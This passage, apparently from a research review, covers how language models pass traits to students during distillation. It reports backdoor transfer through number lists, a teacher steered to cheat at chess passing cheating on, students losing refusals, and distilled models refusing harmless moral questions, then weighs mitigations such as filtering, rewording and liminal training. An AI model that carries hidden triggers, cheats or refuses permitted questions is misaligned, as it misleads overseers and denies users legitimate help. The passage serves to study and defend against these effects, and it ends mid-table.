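Tang and colleagues compared many pairs of small models and reached a different conclusion. They varied the starting weights, the order and content of the original training data, the size and the architecture, and found statistically significant transfer in every condition. The table shows some of these results alongside the earlier ones. For Tang and colleagues, it gives the share of students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did, and those students' median gain in probability.

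| Study | Teacher and student | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and colleagues | GPT-4.1 nano to Qwen2.5 | Numbers | No reliable transfer |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Qwen3.6 to Nemotron 3 | Ordinary answers | 9.5% accuracy in counting, against 9.3% for a control |
| Tang and colleagues | Same Pythia model | Numbers | 97% of students; median gain 35.3 points |
| Tang and colleagues | Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | Numbers | 19% of students; median gain 0.8 points |
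| Tang and colleagues | Pythia to OLMo and the reverse | Numbers | 14% of students; median gain 2.5 points |

Cloud and colleagues looked for a clear rise in how often a student named an animal. Tang and colleagues instead measured the probability the student assigned to the animal's name, which can reveal a change too small to alter most answers. They also trained students under many combinations of settings and checked whether any produced more transfer than chance would. Such a search can find an effect that an average over a few runs would hide, but it doesn't show that the effect is common.

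They also used different models, small base models without instruction tuning, and gave the teachers their preferences by training instead of by instruction. Pythia and OLMo split text into tokens in similar ways, which may help a number have the same meaning in both. The strongest transfer between Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

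The results show that traits can transfer without shared weights, but sharing them makes a large difference when students learn from sampled numbers. Liu and colleagues likewise found substantially weaker transfer between different models. A developer who distils a model into a smaller one from another family therefore probably runs less risk of passing on traits the data do not mention, but can't assume there is none.

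### When the student writes the text

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested whether on-policy distillation, in which the student trains only on its own writing, is safer when the teacher is misaligned. They trained each teacher to give harmful answers in one kind of task, such as medical advice or comments on sports writing. The student started from the original, well-behaved model, and the teacher scored the student's answers to harmless requests on many subjects.

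The original Llama model gave harmful but coherent answers 6.7 per cent of the time, while the teachers averaged 83.3 per cent. Students trained on the teachers' filtered text reached 57.6 per cent. On-policy distillation raised this to 67.2 per cent, close to the 71.5 per cent for students that learned from the teachers' full probabilities.

The students might have written a few harmful answers, which the teacher's scores then reinforced. To test this, Askin and colleagues filtered out 15 to 20 per cent of the students' answers before each update. Transfer was about as strong as before, so the teacher's scores on acceptable text must also have moved the students towards harmful behaviour.

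These requests were harmless, but many were related to the trait because they asked for advice and criticism, as the teacher's harmful training had done. When the researchers used mathematics problems instead, on-policy distillation produced a rate of only 24.5 per cent, even with about six times as many problems as requests. Variety may also matter. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) found that random numbers and gibberish transferred a bias more effectively than narrow medical data did.

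Another test separated the effect of the teacher from that of the data. One Qwen model had become harmful as a medical tutor and another as a summariser of sports articles. With the medical model as teacher, the student gave harmful medical tutoring 65.2 per cent of the time after training on the medical model's answers, and 61.5 per cent after training on the sports model's answers. With the sports model as teacher, the rate was below 10 per cent whichever model had written the answers. The teacher mainly determined the task on which the student became harmful. The choice of prompts had a large effect on how harmful the student became.

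Tang and colleagues found that preferences for animals also transfer through on-policy distillation, including in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Pairs that shared a model had no consistent advantage. The students' text never mentioned the favourite animal, but the teacher supplied probabilities for every possible next token, including animal names, so it could still raise the favourite's probability directly.

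To test how much animal names contributed to the transfer, researchers removed them from the loss in a version of the experiment that used only the teacher's most likely tokens. Transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained when a small Pythia model taught a larger one. Much of the transfer between different models may therefore come from an ordinary signal that a text filter can't detect.

### Abilities, backdoors and cheating

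A single sentence of instruction can make a model prefer owls. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether more complicated behaviour could transfer. They built a small neural network that turns four whole numbers into four others, and trained a Qwen model, the teacher, on 50,000 examples of its behaviour. The network's weights were random, so no language model could have been trained on this function before. The teacher then wrote 250,000 continuations of word lists and 10,000 answers to everyday instructions, and the researchers removed any that contained digits or words from the task.

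The teacher scored 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The student scored 0.38, and the best linear formula scored 0.27. The student had therefore learned part of the function from text unrelated to it. A student trained only on the teacher's sampled words scored 0, but it always answered with four numbers, which the original model almost never did.

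In a second task, counting letters, a student trained on its teacher's ordinary answers improved from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent. A control student trained on answers from the original model scored 26.6 per cent. With a different set of trainable weights, the student scored 59.8 per cent, compared with the teacher's 95.2.

Training on lists of numbers also transferred a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is present. The teachers answered in French for 95.5 per cent of prompts that contained a female name. Their students did so for 23.5 per cent of such prompts and never for prompts with male names or no name, although the students' training data contained neither names nor French.

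The researchers then steered a teacher to cheat at chess against a program it couldn't beat fairly. After training on 100,000 of the teacher's number lists, students attempted to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games. The original model attempted to cheat in 10.9 per cent, and students of teachers without the cheating vector did so in at most 7.3 per cent.

Dubiński and colleagues made several choices that helped these traits transfer. For the random function, the chess game and the main backdoor result, students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens instead of from sampled text. In several experiments, they also restricted LoRA to the layers that move information between tokens, which they acknowledge is unrealistic for production systems. For the main backdoor test, they kept only the half of the number lists most characteristic of the teacher. When they used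 sampled numbers alone, the student needed 4.5 million lists, and its rate of French answers peaked at 17 per cent before falling to 8.5 per cent. The researchers present the results as proof that such transfer can happen, without claiming that it is common in practice.

The random function also challenges the idea of a single steering vector. The researchers trained a vector directly on the task, and on ordinary test inputs it scored 0.39 to the student's 0.38. When they moved every input halfway between whole numbers, the vector's score fell to 0.11 and the student's only to 0.29. The vector acted on one layer, so a more elaborate version might do better, but the student had clearly learned something broader than this one direction.

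### Extra traits without a close match

Subliminal learning shows that a teacher can influence how its student behaves in situations missing from the training data, because the same weights affect behaviour in many situations. The bank's student might learn to refuse requests about other people's cards from conversations that contain no such requests, especially if it started from the same model as its teacher. It might also pick up a fault that the bank thought it had filtered out.

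Even when a trait transfers, the student may acquire a related one more strongly, so developers can't rely on this process to pass on useful traits. In Zhao and Zhong's experiments, training on numbers from a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". In 75 per cent of 900 comparisons, a trait other than the teacher's gained most. A student of a cautious teacher might similarly become more hesitant in general without learning which requests are dangerous.

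A trait can also be present in one setting and almost absent in another. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, with Qwen's standard instructions in front of every example. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with those instructions and 12.9 per cent without them, which is not far above the original model's 8.9 per cent. In Feng and colleagues' tests, many students answered "Qwen" when asked to name a favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in stories and everyday answers. If the bank tested its student with short questions, or without the instructions it uses with customers, it could easily miss a trait that appears in ordinary conversations.

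## Whether caution, refusal and bias survive distillation

Most developers want to know whether a copied model avoids hurting people, refuses harmful requests and treats different groups fairly. In 2026, researchers tested all three in student models distilled on material with no obvious connection to safety. Some students took on their teacher's caution, while others lost caution they already had.

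### Learning caution from science answers

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested whether a student could pick up a teacher's attitude to risk from correct answers to science questions. They made two teachers from Qwen3-32B by training it to complete 22 sentences about decisions at work. In one, about a change with a 2 per cent chance of injuring someone, the harm-avoiding teacher learned to hold the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting teacher learned to go ahead.

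In an earlier pilot, a teacher trained to agree with statements about undesirable personality traits accepted serious harm in 74 per cent of test scenarios, up from 47 per cent. But a teacher trained on neutral statements in the same format reached 65 per cent, so the format alone caused about two-thirds of the increase. For the main experiment, Tang and Yen dropped the agreement format. They also trained a control teacher to complete sentences about matters such as units of measurement and the order of lists, and its caution barely changed.

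The teachers then answered questions from a pool of about 16,000, mostly in science and mathematics. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly. Each student trained on one teacher's correct answers, which contained no harmful requests and no refusals. The students were Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and Granite-4.1-8B, none of which shared a base model with the teacher. Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with teachers made from Mistral-Small, which gave six teacher–student pairs.

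They measured caution with ManagerBench, a set of scenarios in which a model runs an operation and must choose between its goal and people's safety. In one, faster routes would halve delivery times but carry a 5 per cent chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. The table shows how often each model chose the safer option. The last column, calculated from these results, is the gap between the two trained teachers' students divided by the gap between the teachers.

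| Model | Before distillation | Unmodified teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Share of the teachers' gap passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-32B (teacher)** | – | 51% | 25% | 56% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% | 46% | 31% | 59% | 88% |
| Ministral-8B | 14% | 25% | 19% | 34% | 48% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24% | 45% | 28% | 52% | 75% |
| **Mistral-Small (teacher)** | – | 37% | 21% | 48% | – |
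| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% | 27% | 31% | 44% | 51% |
| Ministral-8B | 14% | 11% | 10% | 16% | 22% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24% | 31% | 30% | 31% | 1% |

With the Qwen3 teachers, all three students followed their teacher's attitude to risk. When Tang and Yen retrained two of the students with different random seeds, the gap between students of the two trained teachers stayed at 17 to 28 points. The Mistral teachers had much less influence, with no visible effect on Granite. Tang and Yen did not isolate the reason.

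A harm-accepting teacher can make its student more cautious if the student was even less cautious to begin with. The harm-accepting version of Qwen3 chose safety in a quarter of the scenarios, more often than Ministral did before distillation, so learning from it made Ministral slightly more cautious.

The students also picked up some unhelpful hesitation. In scenarios where only property was at risk, the teacher, Qwen3, took the practical option 92 per cent of the time before the researchers trained it to avoid harm and 87 per cent afterwards. Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 94 to 85 per cent after it learned from the harm-avoiding Qwen3.

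Even so, similar averages are weak evidence of a close copy. This student chose safety in 59 per cent of the scenarios and its teacher in 56 per cent. Those averages would be just as close if the two models' choices were unrelated, in which case they would agree about 51 per cent of the time.

### Scores and single words can carry caution

Caution also transferred through on-policy distillation, where the teacher only supplies scores. Qwen2.5-7B chose safety in 35.8 per cent of scenarios after training with the harm-avoiding teacher and 28.4 per cent after training with the harm-accepting one. For Granite, the figures were 42.5 and 33.4 per cent. These gaps are smaller than those after training on teacher-written answers, but the training questions and settings also differed.

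Tang and Yen looked for the parts of the written answers responsible for the difference by identifying divergence tokens, where the two teachers would choose different words. These made up about 2 per cent of the answers and were often ordinary words such as "how" or "hold". Ignoring them during training cut the gap between students from 28 to 20 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23 to 10 for Granite. Ignoring the same number of other tokens did not reduce the gap by a similar amount.

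Paraphrasing the answers with another model didn't remove the gap either, and sometimes it added the paraphraser's own attitude. After Ministral, the least cautious of the three students, reworded the answers, Qwen2.5-7B became 10 to 27 points less cautious than before distillation, whichever teacher had written the originals. Later safety training raised caution if it taught students to prefer safe replies to unsafe ones, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still scored 7 to 13 points below students of the unmodified teacher.

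### Students that lost their own refusals

Refusing a harmful request is a different skill from choosing the safer of two plans. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested whether small models that already refused many harmful requests still did so after distillation on harmless tasks. They used three pairs of models: Llama with 8 and 3 billion parameters, Gemma with 9 and 2 billion, and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 3 billion.

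The training data were about 11,000 everyday instructions, such as a question about which percussion instruments are easy to learn. Half of the loss came from reference answers and half from the teacher's probabilities. The same data came in two formats. The chat format used each model's chat template, the markers that show where a user's message ends and the model's reply begins. The plain format replaced those markers with ordinary headings.

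All the main tests used the chat format, which a deployed assistant would also use. The table shows how often models complied with harmful requests from two benchmarks, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench. The last column is for models trained only on the reference answers, without a teacher.

| Student and benchmark | Before training | Distilled, plain format | Distilled, chat format | No teacher, chat format |
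|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 28.7% |
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% | 13.3% |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

All three students complied more often after distillation in the chat format, both here and on two other benchmarks. The last column suggests that copying the teacher was not the main cause for Qwen, or for Gemma on SORRY-Bench, because training on the reference answers without a teacher raised compliance about as much. For Llama on HarmBench, however, distillation raised compliance much more than training on the reference answers did.

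Distilling in the plain format protected the students only partly, though it looks far safer in this table. When Budathoki and colleagues also tested them in the plain format, the students distilled in that format complied with 41 to 58 per cent of SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 20 to 45 per cent for the original models. Distillation had weakened their refusals mainly in the format used for training, which users of a chat assistant would rarely see. The students also learned less with the plain format. Gemma's score for matching reference answers rose from 22.4 to 23.6, compared with 30.2 with the chat format.

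Budathoki and colleagues also measured each model's refusal direction, the average difference between its internal activations on harmful and harmless requests. They compared each student's direction before and after distillation, on a scale where 1 means no change. The score was at least 0.97 after plain-format distillation but only 0.53 to 0.75 after chat-format distillation. In a small test with 40 harmful requests, removing this direction from two of the chat-format students more than doubled their compliance. But changes in the direction can't fully explain the increased compliance after distillation, because plain-format distillation more than doubled Llama's compliance on HarmBench while leaving its direction almost unchanged.

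As a remedy, the researchers put half of the examples in each format. Llama kept nearly all of the benefit of the chat format and complied with 23.1 per cent of HarmBench requests, less than with either format alone. Gemma gained little protection, and its compliance on SORRY-Bench was 38.9 per cent, far above the original 16.0 per cent.

Budathoki and colleagues used only general instructions and caution that mathematics or code might have different effects. They also trained only with LoRA and relied on automated judges to decide whether a reply was harmful.

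### How a student can gain caution and lose refusals

These two results fit together once we separate the teacher's influence from the other effects of training. Write $s_0$ for how often the student shows some behaviour before distillation, $s_1$ for how often it does afterwards, and $t$ for the teacher's rate. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the distance to the teacher that the student covers, and $d$ any change that training causes for other reasons. As a rough model,

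$$s_1=s_0+\lambda\,(t-s_0)+d$$

Now compare two students that began as the same model and trained on the same questions, but with teachers $A$ and $B$. If $\lambda$ and $d$ are the same for both, then

$$s_1^A-s_1^B=\lambda\,(t_A-t_B)$$

The student's starting point and the side effects of training cancel out, so Tang and Yen could isolate the teacher's influence. The last column of their table is an estimate of $\lambda$. Budathoki and colleagues mainly measured $s_1-s_0$, which combines the teacher's influence with the side effects.

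One of Tang and Yen's students became more like its teacher on one kind of caution and less like it on another. After learning from the harm-avoiding version of Qwen3, Qwen2.5-7B chose safety in 59 per cent of the management scenarios, up from 35 per cent. But it also complied with 22 per cent of the harmful requests in HarmBench, up from 12.5 per cent, although its teacher complied with only 5 per cent. A likely reason is that the science answers it trained on contain many small choices about how to weigh evidence but no examples of refusing. In another student, Granite, refusals mostly became stronger.

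The strength of the teacher's own refusals also matters, and it is not entirely clear in Budathoki and colleagues' experiments. The paper labels the teachers in one set of results as fine-tuned. In a separate test, fine-tuning the larger Gemma model in the chat format raised its compliance on SORRY-Bench from 12 to 46 per cent. Its student's rate of 51 per cent is close to a faithful copy if the teacher was this fine-tuned model, but 39 points higher than the teacher's if it was the original.

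Budathoki and colleagues argue that the student's format is the main cause of the damage, but their own test supports this less clearly. When only the student or only the teacher used the chat format, compliance stayed within about 2.5 points of the original. The large losses appeared only when both models used it, which could also happen if a weakened teacher passes on its habits when both models read the same format.

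### Distilled reasoning models compared with ordinary ones

The students described so far are research models. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) examined four students that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released for general use. DeepSeek made them by distilling its large reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, into smaller Qwen and Llama models. Kini and colleagues compared each with an ordinary instruction-following model of the same size from the Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1 family.

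On average, the distilled models were about as toxic as the ordinary ones when the researchers had each model continue 1,200 offensive openings and scored the results automatically. The distilled models agreed with or repeated stereotypes more often, in 10.5 per cent of answers to neutral prompts, against 4.9 per cent for the ordinary models. They protected privacy better. When the conversation contained three examples of someone giving out personal details, they did the same 49.7 per cent of the time, against 96.5 per cent for the ordinary models.

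The most striking change was on harmless moral questions, which describe in a sentence or two what someone did and ask whether it was wrong. The distilled models refused to answer 32.00 per cent of these questions, compared with 0.52 per cent for the ordinary models.

These averages hide large differences between models. Each cell in the next table gives the ordinary model's result and then the distilled model's.

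| Model pair | Toxicity score, neutral prompts | Stereotyping, neutral prompts | Refusal of harmless moral questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 11.9 → 23.3 | 16% → 39% | 0% → 49.8% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 32.6 → 15.7 | 2% → 2% | 0% → 15.7% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 8.1 → 19.7 | 0% → 1% | 1.1% → 41.1% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 27.4 → 22.4 | 0% → 0% | 1.5% → 21.4% |

Almost all of the extra stereotyping on neutral prompts came from the smallest model. Toxicity rose in two pairs and fell in the other two. Across the four pairs in the table, average toxicity hardly changed, from 20.0 for the ordinary models to 20.3 for the distilled ones. The reported average for ordinary models is lower, at 17.7, because it includes a fifth model with no distilled partner. Only refusals of moral questions rose in every pair.

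The distilled models hadn't become more cautious in general. They declined only 8 per cent of questions about events after their training data ended, when admitting ignorance would have been sensible, whereas the ordinary models declined 25 per cent. In the paper's overall comparison, ordinary models scored 80 per cent for safety, based on how often they resisted harmful requests, and distilled models scored 20 per cent. A model can therefore refuse a harmless question, such as one about a visit to the dentist, and still help with a dangerous request.

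This comparison can't show whether the students were faithful, because Kini and colleagues did not test their teacher, DeepSeek-R1. If DeepSeek-R1 also refuses about a third of harmless moral questions, the students copied it well. If it hardly ever refuses them, distillation introduced a fault. Kini and colleagues also used KL divergence to measure how far the smallest distilled model's answers had moved from those of its ordinary counterpart, and found a large shift on the toxicity prompts. But a perfect copy of DeepSeek-R1 would also show a large shift if DeepSeek-R1 differs a lot from the ordinary model.

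The comparison also may not show what the students lost, because DeepSeek may have started from different models of the same size and family. If it started from base models that had never learned to refuse, distillation could not have removed their refusals.

### Copies made without permission

A developer whose model is copied without permission has reason to worry that the copy might keep the model's abilities but lose its safeguards. Anthropic's published figures on the copying of Claude measure how much material the copiers collected, not how the resulting models behave.

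The experiments give some reason for the worry. Someone copying a model's coding skill would mostly collect ordinary answers, with few refusals. Budathoki and colleagues found that training on harmless answers can weaken refusals even in students that already had them. Developers also often put safeguards outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Answers to ordinary questions would teach a student very little about these safeguards.

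But Tang and Yen found that a model can pick up some caution from another model's ordinary answers, even when the two models come from different companies. An unauthorised copy could therefore be more cautious than the model its makers started with, yet less cautious than the one they copied. A developer would have to give the copy and its teacher the same harmful requests to show that the copy has lost its teacher's safeguards. It would also have to test the model the copiers started with, which may not be public, to show that the copying caused the loss.

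### What a decisive test would need

The conclusion that a test can support depends on which models it compares.

| Comparison | What a difference can show |
|---|---|
| A distilled model and an ordinary model | The two behave differently, for whatever reason |
| A student before and after distillation | Training changed the student, though not necessarily because of its teacher |
| Students of two teachers, trained on the same questions | The choice of teacher influenced the student |
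| A teacher and its student, case by case | How faithful the copy is |

A decisive test would combine the last three comparisons. The bank from the earlier examples could test its teacher and student before distillation, then distil the student on the teacher's answers. It would also train a control from the same starting model on the same questions, but with that model's own correct answers. If the control also lost its refusals, the cause would be the training itself rather than imitation of the teacher.

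The bank would then give all four models the same requests, chosen to be unlike the training data. These should include requests for other people's card details or delivery addresses, harmless questions that sound risky, and decisions that weigh money against someone's safety. The bank should compare the answers one by one and allow for how often the teacher gives different answers to the same request.

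Detecting small differences would require repeated training runs, because when Tang and Yen retrained the same student with a different random seed, its caution sometimes changed by 4 to 9 points. The bank would also need enough requests of each kind. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between refusal rates of 90 and 80 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, requires about 200 requests per student.

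## Engineering practices for a closer copy

Engineers adjust distillation either to make the student match its teacher more closely or to keep some of the teacher's traits out of the student. Most practices that serve one aim work somewhat against the other.

### Matching the teacher's full probabilities

A sampled answer shows only one of the responses a teacher might give. If the teacher refuses a borderline request 2 per cent of the time, ten sampled answers have an 82 per cent chance of containing no refusal. A single example that includes the teacher's full probabilities shows that a refusal is possible. These probabilities help most when there are too few samples to show the teacher's less frequent responses.

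A full set of probabilities takes up a lot of storage. The vocabulary of the small Pythia models has 50,304 tokens, so engineers often keep only the teacher's $K$ most likely tokens at each position. In the simplest version, which Tang and colleagues tested, the part of the loss that depends on the student is

$$-\sum_{a\in S_K} q(a\mid c)\,\log p(a\mid c)$$

where $S_K$ is the set of tokens kept. The student's probabilities must add up to 1, so this loss is lowest when it gives every token outside $S_K$ a probability of zero. If "Sorry" falls just outside the set, training pushes the student never to refuse, although the teacher sometimes does. With $K=1$, the students became so poor at predicting ordinary text that Tang and colleagues excluded them.

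Keeping fewer tokens doesn't block unwanted traits either. In the same experiments, a preference for bears transferred most strongly when $K$ was between 5 and 30.

Full probabilities also don't cure the failed optimisation that Stanton and colleagues found in image classifiers.

### More varied inputs and longer training

More varied inputs address the bank's original problem, a request that never appears in the training data. Collecting more logs is a slow way to solve it. If callers ask about someone else's card once in 100,000 conversations, the bank would need ten million conversations to expect 100 examples. Its staff could write 100 examples in a day, but only if someone thinks of the request first.

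Longer training can help when a student hasn't yet matched its teacher on the training data. The gains can be small, as they were when Stanton and colleagues trained a student for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300.

The kind of variety matters as well as the amount. Askin and colleagues sorted requests by subject (medicine, finance or sport) and by task (advice, tutoring, criticism or summarising). Students of a misaligned teacher became harmful mainly on the task where the teacher was harmful, and the subject mattered less. If caution spreads in the same way, a bank should vary the tasks in its training prompts before adding more financial topics. It should also vary the format, since mixing prompt templates preserved some refusals in Budathoki and colleagues' students.

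### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation addresses errors that build up when a student continues from its own text. In 2023, Agarwal and colleagues adapted it from DAgger and similar methods in robotics. Their version works as follows:

1. Engineers start with a student that already writes reasonable answers, since a teacher can't usefully correct gibberish.
2. At each training step, the student answers a batch of prompts with probability $\lambda$. Otherwise the batch comes from a fixed set of answers.
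3. The teacher gives its probabilities for the next token at every position in those answers.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

With $D$ as the average divergence per token, the loss is

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{data}}\big[D(x,y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[D(x,y)\big]$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives ordinary distillation on fixed text, and setting it to 1 trains the student only on answers it writes itself. Training treats the student's answers as given, so it doesn't encourage the student to choose answers on which it can easily agree with the teacher.

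Agarwal and colleagues distilled a teacher with about 3 billion parameters into students with 77 million to 800 million. On-policy distillation improved the students' task scores 2.1 times as much as older distillation methods did in summarising, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic. Higher task scores are only indirect evidence that a student behaves like its teacher.

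By 2026 on-policy distillation was in wide use. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* calls it a core technique for training a language model after its initial training on text. The paper says the method works only if the student and teacher have compatible ways of reasoning and the teacher offers abilities that the student hasn't already met in training. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes an addition to the training software Miles. In its example, a Qwen student picked up its teacher's habit of reasoning more briefly without losing performance. The engineers gave no reward for short answers, so the habit came from the teacher's scores alone.

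*Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that the common version of on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores only the token the student wrote, is brittle over long tasks. Engineers can also combine the teacher's scores with rewards for results, as Agarwal and colleagues and LMSYS both describe. This can pull the student away from its teacher wherever different behavior earns more reward.

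### A closer match carries more unwanted traits

Askin and colleagues' experiments with harmful teachers provide the clearest measurements of how these methods affect a disposition. The table, calculated from their Llama results, shows how much of the gap between the original student's and the teacher's rates of harmful answers each method closed.

| Training signal | Varied requests | Mathematics problems |
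|---|---|---|
| Text sampled from the teacher | 66% | 25% |
| The student's own text, with the teacher's score for each token | 79% | 23% |
| The teacher's text with its full probabilities | 85% | 28–33% |

The last cell is a range because the paper gives two slightly different averages.

On varied requests, students trained on richer signals copied the teacher more faithfully, which in this experiment made them more harmful. An engineer who wants the teacher's caution to carry over to unusual requests would therefore choose the conditions in the bottom row of the first column, but those conditions also pass on faults nobody has noticed.

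Askin and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, giving misaligned students a well-behaved teacher and ordinary requests. All three methods brought the students' rate of harmful answers back close to its original level. This may overstate how well caution transfers, because the students had already been through extensive safety training and the teacher may only have revived it. Still, the result suggests that a richer signal is worth using only when engineers have good reason to trust the teacher.

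### A student with a different starting point

Engineers often start the student from weights derived from the teacher because this improves distillation. According to *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), this can also enable subliminal learning. Starting from an unrelated model should reduce subliminal learning.

When the training data are lists of numbers, students pick up a teacher's traits far more often if they share its base model. Liu and colleagues instructed Qwen, Llama and Gemma models to prefer owls and had each generate 40,000 lists. For each pairing of teacher and student, they selected the 10,000 lists that most suggested owls to the student and trained it on those. Students that shared a model with their teacher named the owl 7 to 29 per cent of the time, while no student of a different model exceeded 2.1 per cent. In a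 similar test with a malicious teacher, Qwen students of a Qwen teacher gave harmful answers 45 per cent of the time, while every student of a different model stayed below 1 per cent.

Ordinary text, however, can pass a teacher's traits to a student from a different model family. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) instructed a Qwen teacher to love owls, wolves or elephants. They trained a Llama student on the teacher's answers to everyday requests and olympiad mathematics problems, after removing answers that mentioned the animal or used related words. The student still named the teacher's animal 34 per cent of the time. Tang and Yen's students likewise took on some caution from teachers of other families. In on-policy distillation, Tang and colleagues found that in 13 of 30 pairs, a teacher from a different model passed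 on more of its preference than one from the student's own model.

Choosing a model with a reputation for resisting subliminal learning is also risky. Blank and colleagues found much weaker subliminal learning in a small Gemma model than in a Qwen one. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) also found this when the students trained on lists of numbers. But when they trained on mathematical reasoning, the same Gemma model's probability of naming the teacher's animal rose by 13.3 points, compared with 0.3 for the Qwen model.

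An unrelated student also matches its teacher less closely. In Stanton and colleagues' experiments, students reached nearly complete agreement with the teacher only when they started with a large share of its final weights. A student from another model family is also less likely to reason in a way compatible with the teacher's, which on-policy distillation requires.

### Filtering and rewriting the data

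Filtering out examples in which the teacher shows a fault works when a reader or another model can see the fault, but it doesn't stop subliminal learning. Besides the animal experiment, there is a study by Prasanna and colleagues of teachers with a hidden habit, such as flattering the user. They removed every training example that a model flagged as showing the habit, but the students could still describe the habit about as often as students trained on all the examples.

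Engineers could also filter the data statistically, by discarding the answers with the largest "preference gaps". This measure, from Liu and colleagues, is how much more likely an answer becomes when a model is told to hold some trait. One of their experiments suggests that filtering once, before training, would not be enough. After each pass through the data, they replaced 3,000 of the 10,000 examples, either with random ones or with those that had the largest gaps for the current student. Choosing by the updated gaps strengthened the trait in all six combinations of model and animal, in some runs by more than 90 points. The examples that carry a trait most strongly therefore seem to change as the student does.

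Rewriting is meant to destroy the hidden signal while keeping the content. The table shows Prasanna and colleagues' results for several changes to the data, including one that repeats a small set of examples without rewriting them. Total training was the same in every row.

| Change to the training data | Student names the teacher's animal | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond filtering | 34% | 77% |
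| Questions reworded | 22% | 78% |
| Answers reworded a few paragraphs at a time | 11% | 73% |
| Whole answers reworded at once | 5% | 53% |
| 1,000 examples repeated 16 times, instead of 16,000 used once | 2% | About the same |

Rewording the answers removes part of what the student was supposed to learn, partly because the Llama model that reworded them often shortened long solutions. Rewording the questions leaves the teacher's reasoning intact, so the student still learns what it was supposed to, but most of the trait remains too. Yanagisawa and colleagues also found that rewording prompts often failed to stop transfer. Replacing up to a fifth of the examples with answers from the original student offered no advantage, because it reduced the gain in mathematics along with the trait.

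Repeating a small set of examples was the best way to limit the transfer of hidden traits, possibly because the student memorised particular wordings instead of learning the pattern behind them. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that more new examples strengthen subliminal learning. Prasanna and colleagues saw signs of the same effect in experiments on hidden habits, but are unsure how well it extends to more complex traits such as misalignment. Repetition may also fail to limit transfer when the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities. When Tang and colleagues trained students this way on text the students had written, a few hundred distinct samples, each used many times, produced about 90 per cent of the transfer that 20,000 did. A small set of examples also gives engineers less of the variety they need to cover unusual requests.

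### Limiting drift during training

Other remedies leave the data alone and change the training. Yanagisawa and colleagues' method, liminal training, penalises the student for moving away from its own original probabilities, $p_0$:

$$L=L_{\text{text}}+\lambda(t)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,p)$$

The weight $\lambda(t)$ stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero. This is meant to hold the student in place early on, when it might pick up the trait, and let it learn the task later.

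In a test of five models, students trained on mathematical reasoning written by teachers with favourite animals. Ordinary training raised the average probability of naming the teacher's animal by 3.32 points, and liminal training by 0.85. Liminal training reduced the average gain in mathematics only from 23.0 to 22.2 points, although for Llama the gain fell from 34.8 to 27.5. In another test, the teacher solved the problems in French. After ordinary training, the student answered English questions in French 75 per cent of the time on average, while after liminal training the rate stayed at the original 5.5 per cent. The student's mathematics score rose from 29 per cent to 59 with ordinary training and to 52 with liminal training. Applying the liminal training penalty only in the last pass worked much worse.

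This result seems to conflict with Feng and colleagues' finding that penalties on large weight changes strengthen subliminal learning, but the two penalties restrict different things. Feng and colleagues' penalty limits how far the weights move, which may favour one simple change such as adopting the preference, whereas liminal training limits how far the student's outputs move. Yanagisawa and colleagues say they haven't identified why their method works.

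Engineers can use liminal training without knowing which trait they are trying to stop, so it could also hold back traits they want, such as a cautious teacher's refusals. Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried to test it on misalignment but couldn't reliably produce subliminal misalignment in their models, so the evidence covers only preferences and style.

Liu and colleagues' method, corridor regularisation, targets a single trait. Before training, they prepare a fixed set of answers and a formula that combines the student's log-probabilities for them into one number. The number rises as the student becomes more like a model instructed to have the trait. If $\delta$ is the change in this number since training began, the loss becomes

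$$L=L_{\text{text}}+\lambda\big[\max(0,\delta-h)^2+\max(0,l-\delta)^2\big]$$

The student learns normally while $\delta$ stays between the limits $l$ and $h$, and incurs a penalty outside them.

| Model and trait | Ordinary training | With the limit | Change in task accuracy |
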